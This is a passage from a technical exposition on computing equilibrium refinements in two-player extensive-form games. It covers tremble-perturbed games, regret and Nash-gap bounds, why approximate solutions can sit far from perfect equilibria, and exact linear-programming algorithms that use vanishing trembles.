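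Bernasconi and colleagues omit the loss caused by the trembles from one of their theorems. They add a small entropy term to the payoffs of the perturbed game and bound the Nash gap of any strategies close to the resulting equilibrium. The bound has one part for the distance to that equilibrium and one for the entropy term. In the stop/leave game with a tremble of 0.01, both parts can be made arbitrarily small while the Nash gap in the original game stays near 0.05. The proof considers only deviations allowed in the perturbed game, so the theorem holds for the gap in that game. A bound on the gap in the original game must also include the loss caused by the trembles.

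The same paper also states that a method which solves a perturbed game with a fixed tremble provably fails to reach a Nash gap of zero or a regret of zero at the information sets. This is true when a forced mistake lowers the player's payoff. In matching pennies, however, the perturbed game has the same equilibrium as the original, an even mix of heads and tails, so the Nash gap is zero.

### Regret after a mistake

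The second derivation concerns a single information set I. Let π(I) be the probability that play reaches I when both players follow the computed strategies. Unlike the probability in the definition of information-set regret, π(I) includes the player's own moves on the way. The player's expected payoff splits into two parts:

π(I) · (payoff if play reaches I) + (1 − π(I)) · (payoff if it does not).

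If the player changes their strategy only at I and at their own later information sets, π(I) and the payoff on paths that avoid I stay the same. Under perfect recall, the same earlier moves by the player lead to every node of I, so the player's strategy doesn't affect how likely each node is once I is reached. A change that raises the payoff after I by r therefore raises the payoff of the whole game by π(I)·r. If the change respects the trembles, it can raise the whole game's payoff by at most δ, so r is at most δ/π(I).

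Information-set regret also allows deviations that ignore the trembles. The trembling copy handles these as before, now counting only the D′ moves that the player can still make from I onward:

regret at I ≤ δ/π(I) + Δ·D′·m·ξ.

In the stop/leave game, let the tremble be 0.01 and δ be 0.001. Player 2 could gain 5·x(go)·(0.99 − y(take)) by taking as often as the trembles allow. Since this gain is at most 0.001 and x(go) is at least 0.01, y(take) is at least 0.97. Player 2 therefore leaves with probability at most 0.03, and the regret at that decision is at most 0.15. The general formula, with m − 1 in place of m, also gives 0.15, of which 0.1 comes from δ/π(I) and 0.05 from the tremble. Without the tremble, the same δ would allow player 2 to leave every time, and the regret would be 5.

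The guarantee weakens quickly when a decision is reached only after several mistakes. Suppose player 1 must make three mistakes before player 2 can take the 5. With a tremble of 0.01, play may get there only once in a million games. A player 2 who always leaves gives up at most 5 · 10⁻⁶ on average, so this behavior is compatible with a δ of 0.001. To bring the avoidable part of the regret, δ/π(I), down to 0.01, δ must be 10⁻⁸. In general, π(I) can be as small as the probability of the chance moves times ξᵏ, where k is the number of mistakes by either player on the way to I, so the δ that a user needs shrinks as a power of the tremble.

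A player's own mistakes also count toward k. If a player reaches I only through their own tremble, playing better there adds almost nothing to their expected payoff over the whole game. This is a drawback for anyone who wants an EFPE, in which players also plan for their own mistakes.

The closest published result is in Etessami's *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014), which studies games with three or more players. Etessami starts from a weaker condition that tests one information set at a time. Every action has positive probability, and an action may have probability above ε only if, with all other play held fixed, switching to it comes within a small tolerance of the player's best choice there. He splits the payoff by whether play reaches the information set, as above, and uses the fact that play reaches every node with probability at least εʰ, where h is the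 height of the game tree. He then works from the last information sets back to the first, adding up the errors. If the tolerance is εʰ⁺¹/(h + 1) and ε is small enough in proportion to the accepted regret r, no player can gain more than r by deviating in any subgame.

In a tree of height 10 with ε = 0.01, this tolerance is about 10⁻²³. Writing it down takes only about 77 binary digits, so its size does not matter for Etessami's purpose, which is to classify how hard the problem is. But the running time of an iterative method grows with 1/δ, not with the number of digits, so such a method cannot realistically reach this tolerance.

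### From accuracy to iterations

Suppose one method's gap after T iterations is exactly 1/T and another's is exactly 1/√T. With a tremble of 0.01, reducing the avoidable regret at a decision to 0.01 takes the following numbers of iterations.

| Mistakes before the decision | Chance of reaching it | δ needed | Iterations at 1/T | Iterations at 1/√T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10⁻² | 100 | 10⁴ |
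| 1 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁴ | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁶ | 10¹² |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁸ | 10¹⁶ |

Each further mistake multiplies the number of iterations by 100 at the faster rate and by 10,000 at the slower one. The constants in the actual bounds multiply these counts further. For a game as small as Kuhn poker, they are about 190 for EGT, including the factor that the printed theorem omits, and about 4,600 for perturbed CFR+. With these constants, the last row becomes 2 · 10¹⁰ iterations for EGT and 5 · 10¹⁹ for CFR+. At a million iterations per second, EGT would need about five hours and CFR+ about a million and a half years.

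Methods that work one information set at a time can avoid the slower rate. *The Power of Regularization in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2022) adds a strongly convex term to the payoffs, much as smoothing does, and replaces regret matching with a variant of optimistic mirror descent, which uses recent payoffs to predict the next ones. The method's average strategies converge at a rate of 1/T in a perturbed game, while Liu and colleagues prove only 1/T^(3/4) for a game without trembles, so the trembles improve the guarantee. The 1/T rate would move their method from the last column of the table to the one before it, although its constant may grow as the tremble shrinks.

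### Choosing the tremble

A smaller tremble lowers the cost of forced mistakes and raises δ/π(I). To see where the balance lies, write c for the probability of the chance moves leading to I and B for Δ·D′·m, or Δ·D′·(m − 1) in the sharper version. The bound on the regret after k mistakes is then

δ/(c·ξᵏ) + B·ξ,

and it is smallest at

ξ = (kδ/(cB))^(1/(k+1)).

In the stop/leave game, k and c are 1 and B is 5. With a δ of 0.001, the bound is smallest at a tremble of 0.014, where it is 0.14, only slightly below the 0.15 at a tremble of 0.01. If player 1 has to make three mistakes first, the best tremble for the same δ is 0.16 and the bound is about 1.04. With a δ of 10⁻⁸, the best tremble is about 0.009 and the bound is 0.06, most of which comes from the mistakes that the perturbation forces.

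With the best choice of tremble, the regret bound shrinks only as δ^(1/(k+1)). After three mistakes (k = 3), this is the fourth root of δ, so making the bound ten times smaller requires a δ ten thousand times smaller. That takes 10⁴ times as many iterations if δ falls as 1/T, and 10⁸ times as many if it falls as 1/√T.

The best tremble size also varies between decisions in the same game. It is small at a decision reached by one mistake and larger at one reached by three. A single ξ has to be a compromise among them, which fits the Leduc experiments, where middling trembles did best. The bound on the Nash gap also grows with ξ at any δ, so a user who cares only about that gap is better off not perturbing the game.

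Both 2017 papers propose shrinking the tremble during the run. For a method with a rate of 1/T, and decisions up to three mistakes deep, the formula suggests a tremble that falls like T^(−1/4), or by a factor of ten for every ten-thousand-fold increase in iterations. This is only a rule of thumb for a series of separate runs, because the convergence theorems assume a fixed set of strategies, and shrinking the tremble during a run would enlarge that set.

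### Why the bounds are loose

Both bounds cover the worst game of a given size, and the losses in ordinary games are much smaller. In Leduc hold'em, payoffs run from −13 to 13, and a player makes at most four moves on a path, with at most three actions each. At a tremble of 0.01, the first bound allows a tremble cost of about 3 chips for each player, which is more than the one-chip ante a player loses by folding every hand at the first bet. The derivation assumes that any tremble can turn the largest win into the largest loss, but a player can keep playing sensibly after a tremble, so the mistake costs only the difference in value between two actions.

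The worst case for δ/π(I), where every move on the way to I has the lowest permitted probability, is just as rare. In poker, equilibrium strategies mix checks, bets and raises with many hands, so play reaches most information sets with probability far above ξᵏ.

δ also limits a player's combined gain across information sets. Take several of a player's information sets, none of which comes after another, and let r(I) be the most the player could gain after reaching I while still respecting the trembles. The player can improve play at all of these sets at once, and the gains add up, so the sum of π(I)·r(I) is at most δ. For example, if there are 100 such sets, play reaches each with probability 10⁻⁶, and δ is 10⁻⁶, the bound for any single set allows a gain of 1, but the average gain over the 100 sets is at most 0.01.

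Regret matching may do better still because it is scale-invariant. Once the play leading to a rare decision has settled, the method can learn that decision about as fast as a common one. EGT is not scale-invariant, because its smoothed best response depends on the size of payoffs relative to the smoothing weight μ. Payoffs after three mistakes by the opponent are a million times smaller. In the three-mistake version of the stop/leave game, player 2 gains only 5 · 10⁻⁶ by taking the money, so with μ = 0.001 the smoothed response takes it just 50.1 percent of the time. The response becomes decisive only when μ falls to about a millionth, so the power of ξ in the bound reflects how EGT actually behaves.

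After a run, a program can compute the regret at every information set directly, without relying on the bounds. This takes one pass over the game tree for each player, and both 2017 papers did it for Leduc. The check is more informative than the gap. When payoffs are around 1, single-precision arithmetic cannot resolve a gap of 10⁻⁸, but the regret at a rare decision, divided by the probability of reaching it, is of ordinary size.

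### What the bounds leave out

Even if regret is small at every information set, this is guaranteed only against the opponent's computed strategy. At an information set with several nodes, a player's best action depends on how likely each node is. After a mistake, these likelihoods depend on the relative frequencies of the opponent's mistakes in the computed strategy, and a δ-approximate equilibrium constrains them only loosely.

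Suppose player 1 holds one of two hands with equal probability and should bet with neither. Against player 2's computed strategy, betting lowers player 1's expected payoff by 0.02 with the first hand and by 5 with the second. In an exact equilibrium of the perturbed game with these losses, player 1 bets each hand with the minimum probability of 0.01, so player 2, facing a bet, considers the two hands equally likely. In an approximate equilibrium with δ = 0.001, player 1 may bet the first hand with probability 0.11, since the extra bets lose 0.5 · 0.1 · 0.02 = 0.001 on average. Player 2 then assigns a probability of 92 percent to the first hand after a bet. A reply that is optimal under this belief can be a bad one against an opponent who bets by mistake equally often with both hands.

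In their 2018 paper on exact algorithms, Farina and colleagues wrote that the 2017 methods provide "approximate solutions to approximate solution concepts" and do not guarantee finding or approximating an actual EFPE or quasi-perfect equilibrium. The solution is approximate because δ is positive, and more iterations reduce that error. The solution concept is approximate because the tremble ξ is positive, which causes an error that remains however many iterations are run at the same ξ.

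The verdict is correct about the refinements, since neither bound limits the distance to an EFPE. But it omits that an approximate equilibrium of the perturbed game, unlike an ordinary approximate Nash equilibrium, has a guarantee at every decision. At decisions reached only after several mistakes, a useful guarantee may require far more accuracy than a user can achieve.

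## Why can a good approximation still be far from a perfect equilibrium?

The bounds for smoothing and regret minimization do not limit how far the computed strategies can be from an extensive-form perfect equilibrium (EFPE). If two options have nearly the same expected payoff, a player can always choose the worse one and lose almost nothing. Trembles produce many such near-ties, because when two replies differ only after an opponent's mistake, the difference in their expected payoffs is proportional to the small probability of that mistake.

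### Almost an equilibrium, or near one

A pair of strategies is almost an equilibrium if neither player can gain more than a small ε by deviating. It is near an equilibrium if each of its probabilities is within ε of the corresponding probability in some exact equilibrium. In *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, Etessami and Yannakakis (2010) call the first a weak approximation and the second a strong one. They compare a weak approximation that is not strong to a physical system that is only slightly off balance but far from its resting point.

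Suppose a player chooses between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.999. Always playing the worse action loses only 0.001, yet no strategy is farther from the optimal one. A bound on how much the player could gain by switching strategies rules out always playing the worse action only if the bound is below 0.001.

In any single game, a small enough ε guarantees that every almost-equilibrium is near an exact one. How small it has to be depends heavily on the number of players. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that in two-player games, a small enough ε can be written with a number of digits that grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the precision wanted. With three players, even an ε of 1/2^(2ⁿ) can leave the strategies at a distance of almost 1 from the game's only equilibrium.

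Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*, found the same difficulty with trembles. They start from a minimization problem over variables between 0 and 1. Penalties push the first variable to 1/2 and each later one except the last to the square of the one before, giving 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on. The last variable earns a reward proportional to the one before it, and equals 1 at every exact solution. With seven variables, the sixth is about 2·10⁻¹⁰, so setting the last variable to 0 loses only about that much. They turned this problem into a game with 4n + 1 players who have two actions each. For every tremble from 1/2^(2ⁿ) to 1/2, the perturbed game has an exact equilibrium that differs by 1/2 in some probability from every Nash equilibrium of the original game. With 29 players, this holds for trembles as small as 3·10⁻³⁹.

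This repeated squaring cannot happen in two-player games. There, the payoff differences that trembles create shrink only like ξᵏ, where k is the number of mistakes needed before the difference matters. Even so, iterative methods often cannot reach the accuracy needed to get near a perfect equilibrium, because their running time grows with 1/δ.

### A three-by-three game

Bernasconi and colleagues give a small example in which two players move once, simultaneously. The column player pays the row player the amount shown.

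| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Row 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Row 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Row 3 earns less than row 2 against every column, so no equilibrium uses it. Against rows 1 and 2, columns 1 and 3 cost the same, so the game reduces to a choice between column 2 and the other two columns together. If the row player plays row 1 with probability p, column 2 costs 0.3 + 0.2p and either of the others costs 0.7 − 0.4p. These are equal at p = 2/3. The same calculation for the row player gives column 2 a probability of 2/3. The Nash equilibria are therefore

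rows (2/3, 1/3, 0), columns (s, 2/3, 1/3 − s), for any s from 0 to 1/3,

and in all of them the column player pays 13/30, or about 0.433.

The only difference between columns 1 and 3 is in row 3, where column 1 costs 0.6 and column 3 costs 0.2. Column 3 weakly dominates column 1, which means that it never costs more and sometimes costs less. With a tremble of ξ, the row player plays row 3 with probability ξ, so column 1 costs 0.4ξ more than column 3 and the column player gives it the lowest permitted probability. The perturbed game has one equilibrium:

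rows (2(1 − ξ)/3, (1 − ξ)/3, ξ), columns (ξ, 2/3, 1/3 − ξ).

As ξ goes to zero, the columns approach (0, 2/3, 1/3). This limit is the only perfect equilibrium and, because each player moves only once, also the only EFPE.

Now let the column player use (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) instead while the rows stay the same. The row player is still indifferent between rows 1 and 2 and still prefers both to row 3, so the row player has nothing to gain. The column player could gain only by moving probability from column 1 to column 3. The gain is 0.4ξ for each unit of probability moved, and 1/6 − ξ is free to move, so the pair's gap in the perturbed game is

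0.4ξ(1/6 − ξ).

At ξ = 0.01 this is about 0.0006. The columns are still about 0.24 from (0, 2/3, 1/3), and reducing the tremble does not bring them closer.

The same calculation shows how accurate the approximation must be. Column 1 is worse for the column player than column 3 by at least 0.4ξ against every permitted strategy of the row player. In a δ-approximate equilibrium of the perturbed game, the probability of column 1 can therefore exceed its minimum by at most 2.5δ/ξ.

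| δ | Largest excess at ξ = 0.01 | Largest excess at ξ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.25 | no limit |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.0025 | 0.025 |

The probability of column 1 is at most ξ + 2.5δ/ξ. At a fixed δ, a smaller tremble ξ makes the second term larger, so the strategies are guaranteed to approach the perfect equilibrium only if δ shrinks faster than ξ. The bound is smallest at ξ = √(2.5δ). With δ = 0.001, the best tremble is 0.05, and column 1 may still have a probability of up to 0.1. Making this bound ten times smaller requires a δ a hundred times smaller.

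In deeper games, δ must shrink faster than a higher power of ξ, as with information-set regret. If columns 1 and 3 gave different payoffs only after three mistakes by the row player, the wrong columns would add only 6·10⁻⁸ to the gap at ξ = 0.01, and δ would have to shrink faster than ξ³.

Anagnostides and colleagues make this point more generally. Any Nash equilibrium, however unreasonable, becomes an approximate equilibrium of the perturbed game if each player shifts just enough probability to give every action its minimum. The error is proportional to ξ. Computing an equilibrium only to an accuracy of the same order as the tremble may therefore rule out none of the Nash equilibria that trembles are supposed to exclude.

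### Why the usual measures do not reveal the problem

Researchers judge these methods mainly by the Nash gap in the original game and by information-set regret. If the row player uses (2/3, 1/3, 0) and the column player uses (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), the Nash gap is zero because these strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Each player has a single information set, which play always reaches, so the regret there is also zero. Both measures would still be zero if the column player used (0, 2/3, 1/3) instead.

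These measures do no better at a positive tremble. Suppose the row player uses the perturbed equilibrium strategy and the column player plays (s, 2/3, 1/3 − s). For every s, the row player's highest possible payoff against these columns is 13/30, and the column player can hold these rows to no less than 13/30 − 7ξ/30. The Nash gap is therefore 7ξ/30 for every s, or about 0.0023 at ξ = 0.01, and the average of the two regrets is half of that. The largest regret at ξ = 0.01 is even smaller at the wrong answer, 0.0017 with column 1 at 1/6, than at the right one, 0.0023 with column 1 at its minimum. This is because being forced to use row 3 lowers the row player's payoff less when column 1 is common.

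In a two-player game with one move each, a Nash equilibrium is perfect exactly when neither player's strategy is weakly dominated, a result of van Damme's that Anagnostides and colleagues cite. A linear program can check this, and here it would find that (0, 2/3, 1/3) dominates (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). With three players, an efficient test is unlikely to exist, because verifying that an equilibrium is perfect is NP-hard even when all three have the same payoffs. In games with several moves, the domination test applies to complete plans for the whole game, and a strategy that passes it may still not be part of an EFPE.

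Researchers can measure the distance directly only when they know the refinement, which they do only for small games. Bernasconi and colleagues measured it in the three-by-three game. Over ten million iterations, their method came more than ten times closer to the perfect equilibrium than any other. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) and the excessive gap technique (EGT) without trembles were next closest, followed by the versions with trembles of 0.001 and 0.01.

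Trembles are meant to lead to the perfect equilibrium, but a method with a fixed tremble cannot get closer to it than the exact equilibrium of its perturbed game. That equilibrium is about 1.9ξ away when both players' probabilities count, or 0.019 for ξ = 0.01. Methods without trembles have no such limit, but nothing makes them converge to the perfect equilibrium either, and the outcome depends on the path they take. CFR's regret totals keep the small advantage that column 3 gained in early rounds, while the row player was still trying row 3. CFR+ can lose this advantage when it resets negative totals to zero. If both columns' totals are zero at some point after the row player has permanently stopped playing row 3, they stay equal in every later round, and the average strategy drifts toward (1/6, 2/3, 1/6).

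In games with several moves, the result also depends on whether the distance compares sequence weights or action probabilities. Ganzfried uses a tree in which a player can leave and receive 1, or go in and then choose between payoffs of 1 and 0. If the player goes in with probability 0.01, always choosing 0 afterwards instead of 1 changes no sequence weight by more than 0.01. The two strategies are therefore close in sequence weights, even though they choose opposite actions after the mistake. The distance must use action probabilities, as the limit that defines an EFPE does.

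### Two limits that do not commute

Many iterative methods add entropy to the payoffs, as smoothing does, so that the game has a single equilibrium that is easier to find. The tremble ξ and the weight μ on the entropy must then both go to zero, and Bernasconi and colleagues proved that the order matters. If μ goes to zero first, the limit is an EFPE. If ξ goes to zero first, the limit is always a Nash equilibrium but need not be an EFPE, and the three-by-three game is their counterexample.

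The softmax formula shows why. Without trembles, the column player gives each column a probability proportional to exp(−cost/μ), so the ratio between columns 1 and 3 depends only on the difference between their costs:

y(1)/y(3) = exp(−0.4·x(3)/μ),

where x(3) is the probability of row 3. The row player also uses a softmax, and row 3 earns about 1/6 less than row 2, so x(3) is roughly exp(−1/(6μ))/3. This falls far faster than μ does. At μ = 0.01, x(3) is about 2.5·10⁻⁸, and columns 1 and 3 have equal probabilities to within one part in a million. As μ goes to zero, the ratio goes to 1 and the columns approach (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The entropy splits the probability evenly because the reason to prefer column 3 vanishes faster than the reward for mixing.

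With a tremble, x(3) cannot fall below ξ. After subtracting the minimum that each column receives, the ratio of column 1's probability to column 3's is about exp(−0.4ξ/μ). If both ξ and μ go to zero with μ always a tenth of ξ, the probability of column 1 approaches 0.006. It approaches 0.134 if μ equals ξ, and 0.163 if μ is ten times ξ. The joint limit does not exist, because the probability can approach any value between 0 and 1/6, depending on the ratio of μ to ξ. To reach the perfect equilibrium, μ must shrink faster than ξ, and Bernasconi and colleagues build their method on such a schedule.

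They also proved that the equilibrium of the game with entropy is a δ-approximate equilibrium of the perturbed game, with δ proportional to μ. This fits the earlier calculation. If μ and ξ shrink at the same rate, so do δ and ξ, which is not enough in this game.

The method of Ren and colleagues replaces the entropy with a penalty on the squared distance from a reference strategy, but the problem remains. If the reference plays all three columns equally often, the probability of column 1 is about 1/6 − 0.2ξ/μ as μ/ξ falls, until it reaches the minimum at μ of about 1.2ξ. The perfect equilibrium therefore appears at a small but positive ratio of μ to ξ. When μ is much larger than ξ, the result is again close to (1/6, 2/3, 1/6).

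It also matters whether the number of iterations goes to infinity before or after the tremble goes to zero, as Anagnostides and colleagues show with a game in which two players share the same payoff. Both get 1 if both choose the second action and 0 otherwise. Both choosing the first action is a Nash equilibrium, but not a perfect one. They run gradient descent from the point where each player trembles to the second action with probability ε. With a step size of 1, each step multiplies that probability by 1.5 until it reaches 1. Starting from 0.01, the players reach the equilibrium where both choose the second action in 12 steps, and starting from one millionth they need 35. But if an algorithm treats ε as a symbol for an arbitrarily small number, as some exact methods do, the probability is still a multiple of ε after any finite number of steps. It vanishes when ε goes to zero, so the algorithm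 returns the equilibrium where both choose the first action, however long it runs.

### Many equilibria and sudden jumps

One could avoid entropy by solving the perturbed game for a series of shrinking trembles and following the solutions to their limit, but Bernasconi and colleagues argue that this path can be very irregular, with discontinuities, bifurcations and several branches.

Branches appear when a perturbed game has more than one equilibrium. If the entry in row 3 and column 3 of the three-by-three game changes from 0.2 to 0.6, columns 1 and 3 become identical. At every tremble, the column player can then divide their combined probability in any way the trembles permit. A solver might put nearly all of it on column 1 at ξ = 0.01 and nearly all of it on column 3 at ξ = 0.005. Both answers are exact and every limit point is a perfect equilibrium, but the sequence may not converge.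 Multiple equilibria are also a problem for methods that use the current strategy instead of the average, because their convergence proofs usually assume a unique equilibrium.

The equilibrium can jump even when it is unique at almost every tremble. In the extended stop/leave game, player 2 can take 5 after player 1's first mistake or wait for a second mistake worth 20. Suppose the second mistake is worth 2,000 instead. With a tremble of ξ, player 1 makes that mistake with probability ξ, so waiting is worth 2,000ξ. This is more than 5 when ξ is above 0.0025, so player 2 waits as often as the trembles allow. Below 0.0025, player 2 takes the 5 as often as possible. At exactly 0.0025, every mixture is optimal.

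In the only EFPE, player 2 takes the money. But in the exact solution of the perturbed game at ξ = 0.01, with δ = 0, player 2 waits 99 percent of the time. So an exact solution at a fixed tremble is not guaranteed to be near an EFPE. The tremble must first be below the last value at which the equilibrium jumps as the tremble shrinks to zero. How small that value is in general is a question for exact algorithms. Information-set regret does reveal the problem in this example, because player 1 loses 20 on average from the forced mistake at the final decision.

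A jump in the solution is also hard to detect from the gap. At ξ = 0.002, just below the threshold, taking is worth 5 to player 2 and waiting is worth 4, but player 1 goes on only twice in a thousand games, so player 2 loses only about 0.002 per game by continuing to wait. A program that starts each run from the previous solution may therefore stop before it reaches the new one.

### Is sequential rationality enough?

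If the loss from missing the perfect equilibrium is so small, a user may reasonably accept a weaker refinement, and the natural candidate is Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium (1982). It combines strategies with beliefs, which are probabilities for the nodes in each information set. The strategies must be optimal at every information set given the beliefs and the other players' strategies (sequential rationality). The beliefs must also be consistent. This means they are limits of the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives for a sequence of strategies that converges to the equilibrium strategies and in which every action has positive probability.

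Information-set regret measures this property directly. If a sequence of strategy pairs uses every action with positive probability and its largest information-set regret goes to zero, then it has a subsequence along which both strategies and beliefs converge, and the limit is a sequential equilibrium. The limiting beliefs are consistent by definition, and the limiting strategies are optimal at every information set because the regret vanishes. A method that lowers the tremble and the regret together therefore approaches a set of equilibria that all respond sensibly to mistakes, given some consistent beliefs, even if it never comes near an EFPE.

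This is enough to fix the worst examples. In Guess-the-Ace, "yes" is not sequentially rational under any consistent beliefs, because the dealer's shuffle fixes the odds no matter why player 1 makes the offer. There is also some evidence that weaker refinements help in practice. In *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026) adapted CFR to find perfect Bayesian equilibria, which combine strategies and beliefs in a similar way. Their version minimizes regret at each information set under the current beliefs and keeps the beliefs consistent with the strategies. They prove that it is correct for two-player zero-sum games, and it is moderately slower than ordinary CFR. They also used it to build simplified models of larger games that are not zero-sum, and these models were better than those built with unrefined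 Nash equilibria.

But every Nash equilibrium of the three-by-three game is also a sequential equilibrium. Every play of the game reaches both information sets, so the strategies determine the beliefs. A column player who uses (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) believes that row 3 has probability zero and therefore has no reason to avoid column 1. If the row player chooses row 3 by mistake, this column player does about 0.067 worse on average than one who uses (0, 2/3, 1/3). Against a row player who makes no mistakes, the second strategy does no worse than the first.

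The same thing happens in the three-card poker game, where calling a bluff with the ace is sequentially rational even though raising would profit if the opponent called by mistake. Sequential rationality does not settle such decisions, which matter to anyone who wants a program to profit from human errors.

EFPE can also be stricter than a user needs. In Ganzfried's tree, a player who goes in and then chooses 1 earns as much as one who leaves immediately. The only EFPE is to leave, because a player who expects to tremble at the second decision does slightly better by avoiding it. A program that never makes mistakes loses nothing by going in, so its distance from the EFPE does not matter in practice here.

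The weak points of the three-by-three game depend only partly on its exact tie between columns 1 and 3. If the column player loses 0.31 instead of 0.3 by playing column 1 against row 1, the game has a single Nash equilibrium, with column probabilities (0, 2/3, 1/3), and the choice between refinements no longer matters. But against the row player's equilibrium strategy, column 1 is worse than the other columns by less than 0.007, so an approximation with a gap of 0.001 can still give it a probability of 0.15.

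## How do exact algorithms reach the limit of vanishing trembles?

As the tremble shrinks, the equilibrium of a perturbed game can jump from one strategy to a very different one. To find an exact refinement, an algorithm has to make the tremble smaller than the value at which the last jump occurs, then follow the solution as the tremble goes to zero. In two-player zero-sum games this takes polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the game's description. So computational hardness does not explain why iterative methods do not reach an extensive-form perfect equilibrium (EFPE) or a quasi-perfect equilibrium (QPE). The practical obstacles for exact methods are extremely small numbers and the size of the linear programs.

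### Where the tremble enters the linear program

Write player 1's treeplex as Ex = e, x ≥ 0 and player 2's as Fy = f, y ≥ 0. Without trembles, player 1 finds an equilibrium strategy by solving

minimize fᵀv subject to Fᵀv ≥ Aᵀx, Ex = e, x ≥ 0.

The vector v has one entry for the start of the game and one for each of player 2's information sets. The constraint Fᵀv ≥ Aᵀx requires the entry at an information set to be at least the payoff from each action there plus the entries of the information sets that follow that action. Minimizing lowers the entries to player 2's best-response values, and fᵀv is the value at the start.

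For the QPE, Miltersen and Sørensen require every sequence of d actions to have a weight of at least ξᵈ. Let k and l hold these minimum weights for players 1 and 2. The program for player 1 becomes

minimize fᵀv − lᵀu subject to Fᵀv − u ≥ Aᵀx, Ex = e, x ≥ k, u ≥ 0.

The new variable u measures how far each of player 2's sequences falls short of the best action at its information set. The term lᵀu is therefore what player 2 loses by having to give every sequence its minimum weight.

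The EFPE took longer, because Selten's definition treats every information set as a separate player, and the resulting equilibrium conditions are highly nonlinear. Farina and Gatti, in *Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium Computation in Two-Player Games*, showed in 2017 that the sequence form still works. The value of an action in Selten's version differs from its value in the sequence form only by a positive factor and a constant, both the same for all actions at an information set, so the same actions are best. They collect the conditions x(σa) ≥ ξ·x(σ) in a matrix R(ξ), which has ones on the diagonal and −ξ where a sequence meets its parent. In an equivalent form, their program is

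minimize fᵀv subject to Fᵀv − R₂(ξ)ᵀu = Aᵀx, R₁(ξ)x ≥ 0, Ex = e, u ≥ 0.

The earlier example with L, R, S and T shows the difference if player 2 makes the choices. With a tremble of 0.05, L is worth 0.95 in the EFPE program, because the matrix R₂(ξ) carries the loss from the forced mistake back to the earlier decision. L is worth 1 in the QPE program, because that program subtracts the loss only in the objective, where it cannot affect the choice between L and R.

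In the QPE program, ξ appears only in the objective and the lower bounds, but in the EFPE program it multiplies variables, so the constraint coefficients change as the tremble shrinks. Farina and Gatti call the first kind of perturbation additive and the second multiplicative. The multiplicative kind requires much more computation in practice.

### A tremble small enough for every game

A linear program with a solution has one at a corner of its feasible region. A basis lists the variables that may be nonzero at a corner, one for each equation, and solving the equations gives their values. The basis is optimal if none of these values is negative and if bringing any other variable into the basis would not improve the objective. Both conditions require certain numbers to be nonnegative, and in a perturbed program each of these numbers is a ratio of two polynomials in ξ, by Cramer's rule. A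 polynomial changes sign only finitely often, so the signs stay fixed below some positive value of ξ, and a basis that is optimal there remains optimal as ξ shrinks to zero.

In the stop/leave game where a second mistake is worth 2,000, for example, player 2's advantage from taking the 5 is 5 − 2,000ξ, which changes sign at ξ = 0.0025. Farina and Gatti prove that a polynomial keeps the sign of its constant term a₀ for every ξ up to |a₀|/(μ + |a₀|), where μ is its largest coefficient in absolute value. Here the bound is 5/2,005, or about 0.00249, just below the point where the sign changes.

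An algorithm that has not yet solved the game does not know which polynomials will matter, so it has to allow for every possible basis. The coefficients are then determinants, which can be enormous. For a program with n equations and coefficients of at most V, Miltersen and Sørensen use the tremble

ξ* = ½ · n^(−n−1) · V^(−2n−1).

With 100 equations and coefficients up to 10, ξ* is 5·10⁻⁴⁰⁴, which is too small for double-precision arithmetic to represent. But it can be written in about 1,340 binary digits, and the number of digits grows only polynomially with the size of the game. An exact solver can therefore solve the program at ξ* in polynomial time, and the basis it returns is correct for every smaller tremble. An iterative method could not use such a tremble, because its running time grows with 1/δ. Farina and Gatti derived a similar bound for the EFPE.

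Still, Miltersen and Sørensen called their procedure "quite impractical". For Kuhn poker the QPE bound is about 10⁻⁴². For five-rank Leduc hold'em, which has only 390 information sets per player, Farina and colleagues found in 2018 that it is about 10⁻⁵⁸⁸³. Floating-point solvers fail on such small numbers. A solver that uses exact fractions has to carry thousands of digits through each step, and it took 28 minutes to find a QPE of the Leduc game.

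Miltersen and Sørensen also proposed keeping ξ as a symbol. The simplex algorithm moves from corner to corner, and it chooses each move only by comparing numbers. When these are polynomials in a very small ξ, it can compare the coefficients of the lowest power first and move to the next power if they tie. This avoids tiny numbers, although the simplex algorithm can take exponentially many steps. Miltersen and Sørensen expected this method to be much more practical, but in the 2018 tests it was slower than using the tiny tremble, taking 36 minutes on three-rank Leduc compared with 37 seconds. Each step takes more computation, and the algorithm has to start from a corner that is feasible for every small ξ, which tends to be far from the solution. For the EFPE, where ξ appears among the coefficients, it is not clear that a symbolic simplex method can run in polynomial space.

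### Testing whether a basis is stable

Games that need a tremble as small as the worst-case one hardly ever occur. Farina and colleagues' algorithm therefore tries a moderate tremble and checks whether the resulting basis is stable, meaning that it is optimal for every sufficiently small positive ξ.

1. Solve the program without trembles and record the optimal basis.
2. Test whether the basis is stable. If it is, go to step 4.
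3. Solve the program with a tremble, starting from the previous solution, and return to step 2 with the new basis. The first tremble is 1/10, and each later one is half the one before.
4. Write the solution for the stable basis as a function of ξ and let ξ go to zero.

The test in step 2 expands the solution in powers of ξ. Let B(ξ) = B₀ + ξB₁ + ξ²B₂ + … be the matrix of the equations for the basic variables, and let b₀ + ξb₁ + … be the right-hand side. The solution z₀ + ξz₁ + … must satisfy the equations for each power of ξ separately:

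B₀z₀ = b₀

B₀z₁ = b₁ − B₁z₀

B₀z₂ = b₂ − B₁z₁ − B₂z₀, and so on.

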